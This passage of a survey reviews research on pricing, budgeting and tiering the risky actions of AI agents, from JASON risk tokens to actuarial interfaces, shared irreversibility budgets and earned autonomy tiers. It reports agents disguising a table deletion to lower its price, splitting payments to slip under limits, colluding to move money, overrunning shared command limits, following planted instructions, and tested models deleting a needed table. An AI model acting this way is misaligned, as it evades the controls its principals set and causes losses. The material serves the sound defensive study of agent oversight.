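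A foreign intelligence service might pay an employee more than any lost bonus. Molloy and colleagues rely on detection to catch such a spy, since someone who buys a lot of risk and produces little with it is either malicious or incompetent. But this pattern appears only after the spy has read the documents. An AI agent has no salary, so bonuses would not affect it, and any penalty would have to fall on its principal.

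*Beyond Risk-Based Access Control* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2012) argues that charging for risk discourages employees from seeking risky access even when their work requires it. The paper proposes incentives that reward people for taking precautions and do not require an accurate risk estimate for each request. It reports that experiments with human subjects supported the theory. The objection to charging is strongest where the employee bears the cost of the tokens and the organisation gets most of the benefit.

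### Raising the price of repeated attempts

In *Risk Tokens* (2025), Michael Dempsey of the investment firm Compound proposes charging for risk in a different setting. AI companies would charge more for dangerous queries, such as questions about making toxins, and the price would rise exponentially as a user kept asking. This is meant to deter jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer something it should refuse. Dempsey writes that a successful jailbreak often takes 50 to 500 attempts and costs only a few dollars, and that exponential pricing could raise this to hundreds or thousands.

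As a hypothetical example, if the first flagged query cost one cent and each later one cost 5% more than the one before, 50 attempts would cost about $2 and 200 would cost about $3,460. At a flat one cent each, 200 attempts would cost $2.

In the simpler version, a classifier examines the user's prompts and the model's answers to flag risky queries. The more ambitious version would examine the model's internal activity for signs that it is combining dangerous ideas, which might catch a dangerous question that looks harmless. Dempsey also expects the charges to leave a financial trail, so that a company can notice someone spending heavily on risky queries.

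JASON's proposal fixes the total amount of risk and lets people compete for it. Dempsey's scheme sets a schedule of prices instead, so the total depends on how many people are willing to pay. It could deter each individual user while society's overall exposure kept growing with the number of users. Current budgets for irreversible losses by AI agents set a total, as JASON's proposal does.

Dempsey's scheme also depends on knowing who is asking. An attacker who divided the 200 attempts among ten accounts would pay a total of about $3.30, because the price would start again at one cent on each account. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party uses many identities to distort a count. It is much less of a problem for an employer, because the employer knows its employees and issues their tokens itself.

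Pricing also restrains wealthy buyers less than poor ones. A price of $3,460 might deter a teenager but would hardly deter a government weapons programme. A vaccine researcher with 200 legitimate questions would pay the same amount, and Dempsey concedes that only well-funded institutions might be able to afford some research. He suggests allowances and grants, but someone would have to decide who deserves them, and pricing was supposed to reduce the need for such decisions. Refusing to give an answer that could help someone cause a pandemic makes more sense than selling it at any price. JASON's maximum for each document and IBM's hard boundary both allow such refusals, whatever the buyer's budget.

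### Adoption

The US government did plan to make access depend on risk. Two months before JASON's report, the final draft of the NSA's *Global Information Grid Information Assurance Capability/Technology Roadmap* (2004) listed Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC) among the functions to develop for the military's information network.

The paper *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)* explains the design. The system estimates the risk from the person, the computers and their surroundings, then compares it with the limits in a policy. If the risk is too high, the policy may still allow access for an urgent need, perhaps after a superior vouches for the request. Troops under heavy fire could get information that the system would normally refuse. The system records each decision and uses the results to improve later ones.

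RAdAC is more flexible than a clearance rule, but it has no overall risk budget, so many individually justified exceptions could add up to more risk than anyone intended. The paper acknowledges a similar weakness in human decisions: a commander may understand the local consequences of sharing a secret but not the effects on the whole organisation. It forecast full implementation in "2016 and beyond", once developers had found reliable ways to calculate risk and officials had overcome legal and cultural resistance to giving secrets to people without clearance.

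Secrecy News noted at the time that JASON's report didn't analyse the obstacles to adoption or consider how the existing system served the interests of the agencies that would have to replace it. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) found that newer guidance from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence favoured managing risk over avoiding it, but that advocates of this approach typically gave no concrete examples of how their classification decisions would differ. Official policy thus accepted that some risk is unavoidable, but there is no public sign that any agency has issued tokens to ration it.

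## Insurance-style pricing of agent actions

JASON wanted organisations to decide how much risk to accept and then ration it. Insurance companies do this by setting money aside for each risk they take on. *Insuring Every Action*, by Hao-Hsuan Chen of National Chengchi University in Taiwan, applies a similar method to the individual actions of AI agents. Its Actuarial Action Interface, a program between an agent and its tools, estimates how much to set aside in case an action goes wrong and deducts that amount from a reserve. If the reserve can't cover an action, the interface substitutes a safer one.

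### Seven classes of action

The agent's language model never holds a password or key. It can only propose actions, and the interface puts each proposal into one of seven classes. Every class has a safe default, which the interface carries out if it can't allow the original action.

| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | view an order | the action itself |
| Additive write | save an internal note | the action itself |
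| Small payment | issue a coupon | the action itself |
| Modifying write | change an address | record the proposed change without making it |
| Destructive | delete a database table | log the proposal |
| Large payment | refund a costly order | draft it for a person to approve |
| External commitment | email a customer | pause and ask a person |

Actions in the first three classes are free. The interface classifies an action by its effects, so calling a permanent deletion "archiving" doesn't lower its price. Any action that binds an outsider counts as an external commitment, even if it is also a payment, because the agent's owner can't undo it alone. The line between small and large payments doesn't change with the size of the reserve, because otherwise an agent with a large reserve could pass off large refunds as small ones.

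The price of an action is its toll, which Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, defines as:

toll = risk of the action − risk of its safe default

If the result is negative, the toll is zero. The subtraction matters because the safe default can also cause losses. For instance, holding a refund for approval might drive away a customer. The contract fixes every safe default in advance, so an operator can't lower the toll by choosing a dangerous one.

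Risk here is more than the average loss. Chen's main formula is:

risk = (1/γ) × ln(average of e^(γ × loss))

The constant γ determines how heavily large losses count. If γ is 0.002 (an invented value), the earlier $1,000 wire transfer, with its average loss of $20, has a risk of about $60. The refund with a residual loss of $100 barely changes, from $2.00 to $2.21. The formula therefore partly solves the problem that averages hide rare but severe failures.

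### One refund from proposal to payment

Suppose a customer-service agent proposes a $500 refund when the reserve is 500 units and payments up to $50 count as small. The interface processes the proposal in up to three steps, called quote, bind and commit.

In the quote step, the system classifies the refund as a large payment, looks up the safe default and calculates how much to set aside. In a test in *Insuring Every Action*, that amount was 1.5 × (500 − 50) = 675 units. The 1.5 multiplier was chosen for the test, not derived from insurance claims.

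In the bind step, the interface compares the 675 units with the reserve. Only 500 are left, so it drafts the refund for a person to approve. If the reserve had been 1,000, the interface would have set aside 675, leaving 325, and issued a toll-bounded token, which is a capability token with a maximum price. AgentCap's tokens have no maximum price. Two agents sharing a reserve can't spend the same units because the interface checks and updates the balance in a single operation.

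In the commit step, the payment software accepts the token and makes the refund. The token also contains a fingerprint of the data behind the quote. If a colleague has refunded the order since the quote, the fingerprint no longer matches, and the interface has to issue a new quote or fall back on the draft.

The interface doesn't return the 675 units if the refund turns out to be correct. It only logs the difference between the reserve and the actual loss for future pricing, so even an agent that never makes a mistake will run out of reserve.

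Each amount set aside includes a safety margin, and this caution supports a guarantee about total losses. The probability that they ever exceed the total set aside is at most the sum of the probabilities that each individual amount is too small. For this bound to give 95% confidence over 100 actions, each amount must be sufficient with 99.95% probability. The paper proposes calculating the margins by conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives bounds from past errors. At that level, the standard version of the method needs at least 1,999 comparable past cases to give any finite bound, and few companies will have that many for their riskiest actions.

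### Getting the same thing more cheaply

Under the first version of the contract, an agent could avoid the toll by splitting the $500 refund into ten $50 coupons, each small enough to require no deduction from the reserve. The revised contract adds up what one merchant pays one customer over a period, so only the first coupon is exempt. The other nine require 75 units each, which again makes 675.

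That isn't quite enough, because a reserve of 500 would still cover seven coupons, worth $350 in total, before it ran too low. The interface therefore prices all ten together before it issues the first, which it can do only if it has advance notice of all ten.

Chen proves that splitting payments within one such group can't lower the total toll, provided that the running total captures everything relevant to the loss. The proof doesn't cover splitting across groups, so an attacker could still use ten customer accounts to collect ten free coupons (a Sybil attack).

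An agent can also lower the price of an action by disguising it. In one test, an agent put a command to delete a table inside a general-purpose database request. The first version treated the request as an external commitment, set aside 230 units instead of 1,000, and ran it. The revised version examines the command inside the request, but only for the patterns in the test. If a proposal is ambiguous, the interface considers up to five plausible readings and uses the one with the highest price, so that an agent can't benefit from being unclear.

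### The authority frontier

The authority frontier is a curve that shows what share of its requested authority an agent would get at each level of reserve. *Insuring Every Action* measures it in four environments. Two are a refund simulation and a database where three models proposed actions. The other two replay recorded conversations from τ-bench, a public test of customer-service agents for a shop and an airline.

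| Environment | Reserve to release 50% | Reserve to release 75% | Reserve to release 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 289 | 651 | 867 |
| Shop | 576 | 876 | 1,079 |
| Airline | 1,014 | 2,150 | not reached |
| Database | 6,457 | not reached | not reached |

The reserve needed to release half the authority varies by a factor of 22 across the four jobs. It is generally larger where the worst action is harder to undo. Deleting a database table alone requires a reserve of about 6,400 units. One passage of the paper puts the half-release reserve for the database job above 8,000, but it also reports that 55% of the authority had been released at that level, which fits 6,457 better. These figures depend on the losses the paper assigns to each kind of action, so they don't measure how dangerous the four jobs are in practice.

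The refund simulation is the best evidence that a reserve works better than a fixed limit. A fixed cap on each action released 75% of the authority with an average loss of $287, while a reserve of 700 released 77% with an average loss of $147. The losses include the cost of wrongly refusing a customer, so the interface couldn't do well just by blocking everything. But the simulation has only five scenarios, all invented.

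The database results are less encouraging. With reserves up to 6,250, no run deleted the table, and the average loss was at most $227. At 6,500, 53% of runs deleted it and the average loss rose to $947, not far below the loss of about $1,075 without any controls. A reserve large enough for a long day of small changes can also cover one disastrous deletion. A separate maximum for each action, like the one JASON's plan had for each document, would prevent this.

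### What three models did after a denial

The paper also tested the interface on a live database with GPT-4.1 mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5.4 mini. One task was to retire a table that looked unused but was still needed, and the other was to clean up rows marked as stale. Each model did each task five times at each setting.

The interface prevented the loss in all 30 runs because the reserve was 500 and deleting the table required about 6,400. The results table gives the average number of further priced proposals each model made after its first denial.

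| Model | Retiring the table | Cleaning up rows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Persistence matters because each new proposal gives the model another chance to find a wording that the interface underprices. The most persistent model on one task was the least persistent on the other, so an insurer couldn't use these numbers to rank the models.

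With a reserve of 6,500, both GPT models deleted the table in all five runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted it in two runs and never proposed the deletion in the other three. An insurer might reasonably charge different prices for different models under the same contract, but it would need far more than five runs to set those prices.

### Insuring a whole job

The Actuarial Action Interface limits what an agent can do, but somebody also has to compensate the customer when a permitted action goes wrong. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard for this purpose. It covers a job from the first agreement to the last claim.

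For a job such as making slides, the customer can lose only the fee. The fee goes into escrow, where a third party holds it until someone has checked the work. Escrow isn't enough if the agent needs the customer's money before anyone can check the result. In that case, the standard adds an underwriter, who accepts the risk of loss in return for a premium and may require the agent's provider to deposit collateral.

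In the paper's example, a user wants to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. The provider charges a $2 fee, which goes into escrow. The underwriter asks the user for a $0.20 premium and the provider for $1 in collateral, and the agent then receives the $10. If the bank's receipt shows that the exchange went through, the provider gets the fee and the collateral back. If the job fails in a way the policy covers, the user gets the fee back and can claim the loss up to a limit, while the provider may forfeit the collateral. A user who declines the premium, or whose provider refuses to post collateral, can still go ahead if they accept the whole risk.

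Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 such jobs, with the following rules:

collateral = s × M

premium = p × (1 − s) × M × (1 + λ)

M is the money at risk, and p is the underwriter's estimated probability of failure. The share s rises from near 0 to near 1 as p increases, and λ is the underwriter's markup. For a $100 job with a 15% chance of failure and s at 0.5, the provider would deposit $50 and the user would pay $7.50 plus the markup.

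With no markup, 44.6% of users bought cover and users' losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter lost 1,412. A 10% markup gave it a surplus of 3,419. At a 100% markup, only 12.6% of users bought cover and losses fell by just 24%. These results assume that the underwriter knows each job's true probability of failure. When it missed every risk, so that cover was free, 82% of users took it and the underwriter lost 67,483. Strong demand for agent insurance could therefore mean that it is underpriced.

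The researchers conclude that stricter collateral rules generally protect the underwriter but drive providers away. The result about providers was built into the simulation, which assumed that 90% of them would post a negligible deposit and 10% would post the full amount.

The benefit to the underwriter is less clear than the conclusion suggests. For a job with an average chance of failure, one rule required collateral of about 92% of the money at risk and another required about 27%. The underwriter ended up with 1,405 under the first rule and 11,166 under the second. Collateral reduces the loss from each failure, but it also reduces the premium and the number of insured jobs.

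The average failure rate of 15% is also an assumption. Hua and colleagues say they didn't try to match real rates, and they consider estimating risk harder than organising the payments.

### Where prices could come from

Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but according to *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, no set of settled claims for AI agents exists yet. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that companies have detailed logs of their own agents' failures but rarely share them, while public databases cover more companies but lack the detail needed for pricing. Many failures also go unnoticed, because the agent carries on and produces plausible but wrong results.

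Sharing data would help, but the data would soon be out of date. Trout and colleagues point out that the length of tasks agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. A claim from last year may concern an agent with quite different abilities and weaknesses from current ones.

Pricing can be possible even when data is scarce. Trout and colleagues note that nuclear insurers in the 1970s had very little data, yet their estimate of one serious incident per 400 reactor-years was the right order of magnitude. A government report of the time estimated one per 20,000 reactor-years. But a reactor changes little from year to year, so the insurers' estimate stayed relevant long enough to be useful.

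Trout and colleagues, many of whom work for insurers, recommend testing each agent under realistic conditions and using its failure rate in place of claims data. A test measures the current system, including its safeguards, whereas an industry average would hide the difference between a careful company and a careless one. But a test can't measure how much a failure would cost a particular customer.

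*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* tries to estimate that cost from traces, which are logs of an agent's tool calls. In its main example, an agent repairs some code and then changes a live database without a trial run. Eight of the ten steps change nothing and score zero. The code edit scores 0.081 and the database change 0.621. The method combines these into a risk score for the whole run, R = 0.290, and converts it into a probability:

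probability of a loss = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6R)) = 22.1%

With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453, and the premium is $12,324 because it includes a charge for very large losses. The same calculation can run while the agent works, and a rule that stops the agent above 15% would have blocked the database change.

However, the 3 and 6 are default settings, not estimates from claims. Replacing the 3 with a 4 would reduce the expected loss to about $2,800. The trace records the agent's actions, so estimating how often such actions cause losses requires separate outcome data.

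The tests have the same limitation. In a simulated set of customers, charging everyone the same price gave an average error of $17,700, and pricing by trace reduced it to $569. But the simulation generated both the traces and the losses from the same hidden failure rates, so the traces were bound to be informative about the losses. On real coding traces, an expert accepted 295 of 300 risk labels unchanged, but fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss in only 54% of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest.

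A harder test used 5,000 real coding runs. When a failed run was compared with a successful one, the trace score rated the failed run as riskier 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The score is therefore useful for deciding which runs to check, but too weak to support precise prices.

The method also requires a defined role with limited permissions, so that an agent's past runs resemble its future ones. A general-purpose agent has no such history, so an insurer would have to insist on narrow permissions before offering a price.

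### Harms that money can't repair

Even an accurate premium only moves a loss from one party to another. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* used its own rules to estimate losses on 1,000 real coding traces. Changing the prices had no effect on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. That average fell by 72% when the system also intervened in the 18.8% of runs where the expected saving exceeded the cost. Most of the safety benefit therefore came from stopping actions, and the prices helped mainly by indicating which ones to stop.

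Some losses have no agreed price, and Hua and colleagues give defamation, privacy violations and psychological harm as examples. Another limit of their standard is that only the user who hired the agent can receive compensation. If an agent publishes a stranger's medical records, the stranger has no claim under the contract because they aren't a party to it.

The Actuarial Action Interface has a similar gap. It charges nothing for reading, though it keeps a separate budget for how much an agent reads, and *Insuring Every Action* leaves the pricing of privacy to future work. The paper also states that no budget can price the reversal of an obligation to an outsider. Yet in its airline test, the interface classed bookings as external commitments and still allowed them once the reserve reached 750. If the paper is right about such obligations, the interface should send them to a person however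 large the reserve is.

The worst disasters, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, could cost more than any insurer could pay. Ordinary insurers can also fail if one flaw in a widely used model causes losses for many customers at once. Trout and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds, government support and a fund shared by the leading AI developers. These would help pay for the damage, but limits on an agent's permissions would still be needed to prevent it.

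## A shared budget for irreversible losses across many agents

A company can limit each of its agents correctly and still lose far more than it intended. *The Irreversibility Budget*, by Mohammadi and Laurent Bindschaedler of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, describes a company with fifty purchasing agents. Each agent handles one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000, at a limited rate. The company is willing to risk $250,000 in a trading day, and on most days the agents buy at different times and their combined orders stay well below that. Then a supplier's price alert gives every agent a good reason to buy at once, and together they commit the company to more than a million dollars of orders without any agent breaking a rule or anyone approving the total.

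The same thing can happen with a single agent. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend up to $100 per purchase and $250 per day. Three $90 purchases in one day are each within the first limit, but their $270 total exceeds the second, and a check that looks at one purchase at a time can't detect the violation.

Showing agents how much of a shared budget they have used doesn't reliably keep them within it. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave teams of three GPT-6 Sol agents a task with a shared limit of 20 commands. All five baseline teams exceeded it, using between 57 and 72. A live count reduced the median from 70 to 29, but four of five teams still went over. When software outside the agents refused the 21st command, all five teams stopped at 20. Fixed quotas of 14 commands for one agent and 6 for another also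 kept teams within the limit. Each condition had only five runs, but the effect of enforcement is so large that chance is an unlikely explanation.

Finance already has shared limits of this kind. In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule for brokers with direct access to stock exchanges. As SEC staff explain in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a broker must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset total. Brokers that use several control systems must coordinate them. These brokers are adding up money, but a company's agents might also delete data or sign contracts, so a shared budget for agents first needs a way to compare different kinds of loss.

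### Charging for what an order could lose

The term "irreversibility budget" comes from *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), a proposal for controlling military agents. Each tool call gets a score from 0 to 1 for how irreversible it is, and an agent pauses for human authorisation when its total reaches a limit set by the commander. Sahoo didn't test the scheme, but describes an invented scenario in which eight drones may use up to 5 points each and 25 in total, so they can't all use their full allowance.

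Mohammadi and Bindschaedler replace these scores with estimates of residual loss. In their simulation, the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, but the share varies. They charge each order the 95th percentile of its residual loss, which the loss stays below in 95 cases out of 100. For these orders, that is 52% of face value, so the charge for a $50,000 order is $26,000.

Nine such orders use $234,000 of a $250,000 budget. A tenth would bring the total to $260,000 and be refused, but the remaining $16,000 would still cover an order of about $30,000. A cap on face value would have allowed only five orders. Fixed quotas worked for Heng's teams but would be too small here, because each of the fifty agents would get $5,000 and a typical $15,000 order uses $7,800.

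A percentile is a poor measure of rare disasters. The $1,000 wire transfer discussed earlier, with a 2% chance of failure, loses nothing in 98 cases out of 100. Its 95th-percentile loss is therefore zero, and an agent could send any number of such wires without using up its budget. The simulation avoids this problem because every order in it loses something. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler chose the percentile, which financiers call value at risk, because operators know it and it takes little compute to simulate. They note that expected shortfall has better mathematical properties. Expected shortfall at the same 95% level is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, which is $400 for the wire.

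### Three ledgers for one order

The runtime, a program between the agents and their tools, identifies each action's type from the tool and the request, then applies the charge for that type. A compromised agent therefore can't lower its charge by describing a final payment as refundable. If the runtime can't tell what an action is, it applies the highest charge among the matching types.

The runtime keeps one ledger for the agent, one for the workflow (the larger job that the agent is part of) and one for the tenant, which is the company that owns the agents and is their principal. An order must fit within all three. In this invented example, an agent wants to place a $50,000 order:

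| Ledger | Limit | Already reserved or spent | Total with this order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $60,000 | $0 | $26,000 |
| Workflow | $150,000 | $130,000 | $156,000 |
| Tenant | $250,000 | $180,000 | $206,000 |

The runtime refuses the order because the workflow would go over its limit, even though the agent and the company both have room.

For an order that fits, the runtime works in three steps:

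1. **Reserve.** It checks all three ledgers and sets the charge aside in each, in a single indivisible operation like the one in Chen's interface.
2. **Confirm.** When the order goes through, it records the reserved amount as spent.
3. **Cancel.** If the agent abandons the order, or the company successfully reverses it, the runtime returns the charge.

The reservation has to cover the order's final amount. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurance workflow that must send any account with more than $250,000 of past losses to a manager. The workflow checks the total when the file shows $210,000 but doesn't check again after a later document adds $75,000. If an order grew after its reservation, the increase would similarly not be counted against the budget.

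### Fifty agents and a thousand

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated a trading day 300 times, with a price alert that briefly made every agent far more likely to buy. Losses exceeded the $250,000 tolerance in every run with individual limits only, and in no run with the shared budget. The table shows average losses as a multiple of that tolerance.

| Agents | Individual limits only | Shared budget |
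|---|---|---|
| 10 | within tolerance | about 0.48 |
| 50 | 2.4 | about 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | about 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | about 0.48 |

Losses reached 48 times the tolerance partly because the simulation kept the tolerance at $250,000 while the fleet grew. A company with twenty times as many agents might accept twenty times the risk, and its losses would then be 2.4 times its tolerance. The result still shows that a company can't add agents under the same individual limits and expect its total risk to stay the same.

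The 0.48 is the average loss on an order, 25% of its value, divided by the 52% charged for it. The charge allows for bad days, so about half of the tolerance goes unused on an average day.

A circuit breaker, which halts all the agents once losses reach the tolerance, seems simpler, but it is less effective when losses are detected late. Losses reached 1.03 times the tolerance when the breaker detected them instantly and 2.2 times when it detected them 50 time steps late, which is as long as the buying burst lasted. Losses often take days to become visible, whereas the charge to the shared budget is known before the order goes out.

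The researchers also simulated colluding agents that split a $1.5 million transfer into orders small enough to pass the individual limits. With those limits alone, the whole sum got through and total losses reached 3.9 times the tolerance. The shared budget let through $459,000 no matter how finely the agents split the transfer, because the charges for the pieces add up to the charge for the whole. It exempts no payment, so it avoids the small-payment loophole that Chen's interface for pricing single actions had to close.

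Even so, orders worth $459,000 use about $239,000 of the budget. Attackers who can't steal any more can still block nearly all of the company's legitimate purchases until the budget refills.

### The cost in refused work

With a budget equal to the tolerance, all routine orders before the alert went through, but only 14% of the orders in the burst did. Some of the refused orders would have been good ones, since the agents were reacting to a real price rise. The simulation counts refused orders but not the money a company loses by missing them. Routine orders after the burst also had to wait for the budget to refill.

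A larger budget admits more of the burst at a higher risk. At twice the tolerance, losses exceeded the tolerance in up to 33% of runs. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested several ways of sharing a smaller budget more sensibly:

- Limiting each workflow to 60% of the budget protected the others when one went rogue. An innocent workflow's throughput rose from 48% to 89%.
- Limiting each spender to 5% of the budget reduced the colluding agents' haul from $459,000 to $200,000. At the standard charge, though, this limit would also refuse any single order above about $24,000.
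- Allowing an approver to authorise up to 50 extra actions per period restored 93% of the work after a burst and added $75,000 of exposure. The runtime records such exceptions in a separate account, and the study doesn't count them as overshoot because somebody accepted the risk.

The length of the budget period matters too. A budget that refills every day limits a sudden burst, but a patient attacker can continue the next day. Colluding agents that spread their orders over three periods got 72% of those orders through. A single limit over all three periods, set at 1.5 times the tolerance, either stopped everything or made no difference.

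### When the charges are wrong

The ledger guarantees that total charges stay within the budget. The accuracy of the charges determines whether losses do too, as it did with JASON's risk tokens. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested three kinds of error.

In the first test, halving all the charges caused losses to exceed the tolerance in 32% of runs. A charge of 26% is barely above the average loss of 25%, so a fully used budget would lose about $240,000 on average, and slightly worse than average losses would exceed $250,000. Doubling the budget has the same effect as halving the charges, which explains why it produced almost the same failure rate. Charges that were four times too high let through only 5% of the proposed value. This is very costly, but the company would notice it immediately, whereas it would see no sign that charges were too low until the losses occurred.

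In the second case, colluding agents' final transfers were labeled "refundable", which has a lower charge. About $1 million got through, and 77% of runs exceeded the tolerance. The runtime is supposed to prevent this by assigning the labels itself, so the budget's reliability depends on the people who maintain its list of action types.

The third error is the hardest to fix. The event that made all the agents buy also reduced the average recovery from 75% to 25%, as might happen if the whole fleet tried to return goods to one supplier. A $50,000 order then lost $37,500 on average but still cost only $26,000 of the budget. As a result, 59% of runs exceeded the tolerance.

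The budget failed because the shared event made every order riskier than its charge allowed for. Losses that rise and fall together aren't enough to cause this failure. If nine orders always lost the same share of their value, their total loss would exceed their total charge only 5% of the time, the same as for a single order.

The runtime could raise the charges during a burst, but it would have to detect the burst almost immediately. When detection took five time steps in a 50-step burst, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance, and when it took ten, raising the charges was no better than leaving them unchanged.

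A company that doesn't trust its estimates could count the full price of every order against the budget. Its losses on purchases then couldn't exceed the budget, because an order can't lose more than it cost. In a mix of refundable and final transactions, charging by type allowed 1.8 times as much work as a cap on face value, but only 1.2 times as much when the types were similar. For a fleet that makes only one kind of purchase, charging the full price may well be the better choice. It doesn't limit the harm from deleting data or disclosing secrets, which can exceed any purchase price.

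A budget can also count the wrong thing. In Heng's first trial, the teams had a limit of 20 shell commands, but the enforcement software counted entries in an internal record instead. The software made no difference, and the teams ran between 22 and 67 commands.

### Whether agents really act together

The case for a shared budget is strongest if many agents tend to do the same thing at the same time. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler looked for this in 38,452 recorded runs from τ-bench and AgentDojo. In τ-bench, the external actions depended largely on the task and little on which agent was doing it. In AgentDojo, they grouped runs in which agents with different jobs encountered the same planted instruction. On average, the instruction led 84% of the agents in a group to take the same external action, and the lowest figure was 48%.

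The 84% probably overstates how often agents obeyed the planted instructions. The analysis sorts actions into six broad types, such as "pay" and "send", so some agents may have matched only because their own task called for that type of action. In the AgentCap tests, an unprotected GPT-4o followed AgentDojo's planted instructions less than half the time. The runs were also separate tests rather than a fleet with one owner, and they don't show whether losses get worse when many agents act at once. They support the assumption that agents will often take the same action, but not the simulation's assumption about recovery.

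Using models from several companies might seem to be a remedy. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested this idea with seven models and 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared what was left. More capable models resembled each other more, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. Their formula shows why this matters:

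variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

N is the number of agents, σ² is the variance of one agent's remaining behaviour, and ρ is the average correlation between agents. Adding agents shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. In the experiment, the second term was 0.010 and a single model's variance was 0.021, so even an unlimited number of agents would remove only about half of the variance.

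Seven models is a small sample, and trading differs from buying supplies. Similar behaviour also isn't always harmful. When Ross and colleagues gave simulated traders accurate information, adding more AI traders brought prices closer to true values, but pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline when every trader read the same false commentary. A company can't assume that using a variety of models will protect it from a shared false alert, so it still needs a limit on total irreversible losses across its agents.

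### Why a signed token can't hold a shared budget

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest giving agents capability tokens that contain a risk budget, but they didn't test this. Schrock's *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (2026) explains what such a token would need. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can write one, and the IETF's *Internet-Drafts* page states that drafts "have no formal status", so the IETF has not endorsed Schrock's proposal.

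Suppose a company signs a token that lets a purchasing agent spend up to $2,500 in one day. The signature proves that nobody has altered the token, but the token doesn't record what the agent spends. If the agent presents it to two payment services that keep separate records, each will allow the full $2,500, and the agent can spend $5,000.

Schrock's solution is to combine the signed token, called a bounded capability receipt, with a single shared database that every service must consult. The token states what the agent may do, and the database calculates what is left:

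remaining = total − spent − reserved

The database first reserves the amount, as in the irreversibility budget. Immediately before the payment service acts, it checks that the token is still valid and moves the amount from reserved to spent. It then records the outcome. If the connection fails and nobody knows whether the supplier received the money, the amount stays marked as spent, because returning it to the budget could let the agent pay twice. The database returns the amount only with proof that the payment never started. This is stricter than Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's rule, which also returns the charge after a successful reversal.

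The scheme would stop an agent from paying Harrow Paper the same $1,200 more than twice, but it wouldn't prevent the second payment. The database accepts each attempt's identifier only once, but the agent can request the same payment again under a new identifier. A company that wants to pay each invoice only once needs a separate check.

Delegation also works differently when a token includes a budget. If a holder could pass on the budget without contacting anyone, as Niyikiza proposes for permissions, it could give each of ten sub-agents the full amount. Schrock requires the database to deduct a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's before the sub-agent can use it. An agent with $2,500 that gives $1,000 to each of two sub-agents has $500 left, so the database would refuse a third allowance of $1,000.

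All of this depends on every service using the same database. Schrock states that separate databases can't prevent double spending between them, and that comparing records afterwards can't undo it. A company with two unconnected systems would have to divide the budget between them in advance, and neither could use what the other had left.

Schrock's team has built the only prototype, and it doesn't yet implement the whole draft. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler measured a median of 2.6 microseconds to reserve and confirm a charge, but their test ledger ran in one machine's memory and would have lost its balances in a crash. A durable ledger has to save every charge, and a ledger spread over several machines also has to coordinate those machines before it can refuse an overspend. If the agents lose contact with the ledger, the company must either stop them or let them spend without a reliable total.

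## Autonomy tiers earned by track record

An autonomy tier is a named level of permission that an agent enters or leaves according to its track record. A new agent might only read files, while an established one makes payments without asking. A shared budget doesn't account for track record, so a $50,000 order uses up the same amount whether the agent has placed a thousand good orders or none.

Companies can also assign autonomy levels without looking at an agent's track record. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes five levels, from which an organisation chooses according to how much accountability it will accept. The paper predicts that most agents will stay in the lowest three. With earned tiers, an agent's level changes as evidence about it accumulates.

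### Four tiers and a score

In 2026, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) architecture blog published *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design for earned tiers. Each agent has a score from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, efficiency 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance 20% each.

| Tier | Score range | Score needed to enter | What the agent may do |
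|---|---|---|---|
| T1, probation | 0–40 | none | read and list |
| T2, supervised | 41–70 | 46 | also write, with a person approving high-risk actions |
| T3, trusted | 71–90 | 76 | execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| T4, autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | everything, with an audit afterwards |

Every new agent starts in T1, however well it did in tests. To move up, it must keep its score above the entry level for a whole window of 50 actions. It moves down as soon as its score drops below its tier's range. For example, an agent enters T3 at 76 but doesn't leave until its score falls below 71. This gap, which engineers call hysteresis, prevents an agent whose score wavers between 70 and 72 from repeatedly gaining and losing permissions.

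The safety score also has its own minimum, so good results elsewhere can't compensate for dangerous behaviour. An agent drops to a lower tier at once if it falls below this minimum or triggers the prompt-injection detector. If operators reject 30% of an agent's proposals, its safety score can't exceed 70. A gateway outside the agent enforces the tier by blocking forbidden calls, so the agent can't promote itself. When one agent delegates to another, the lowest tier in the chain applies.

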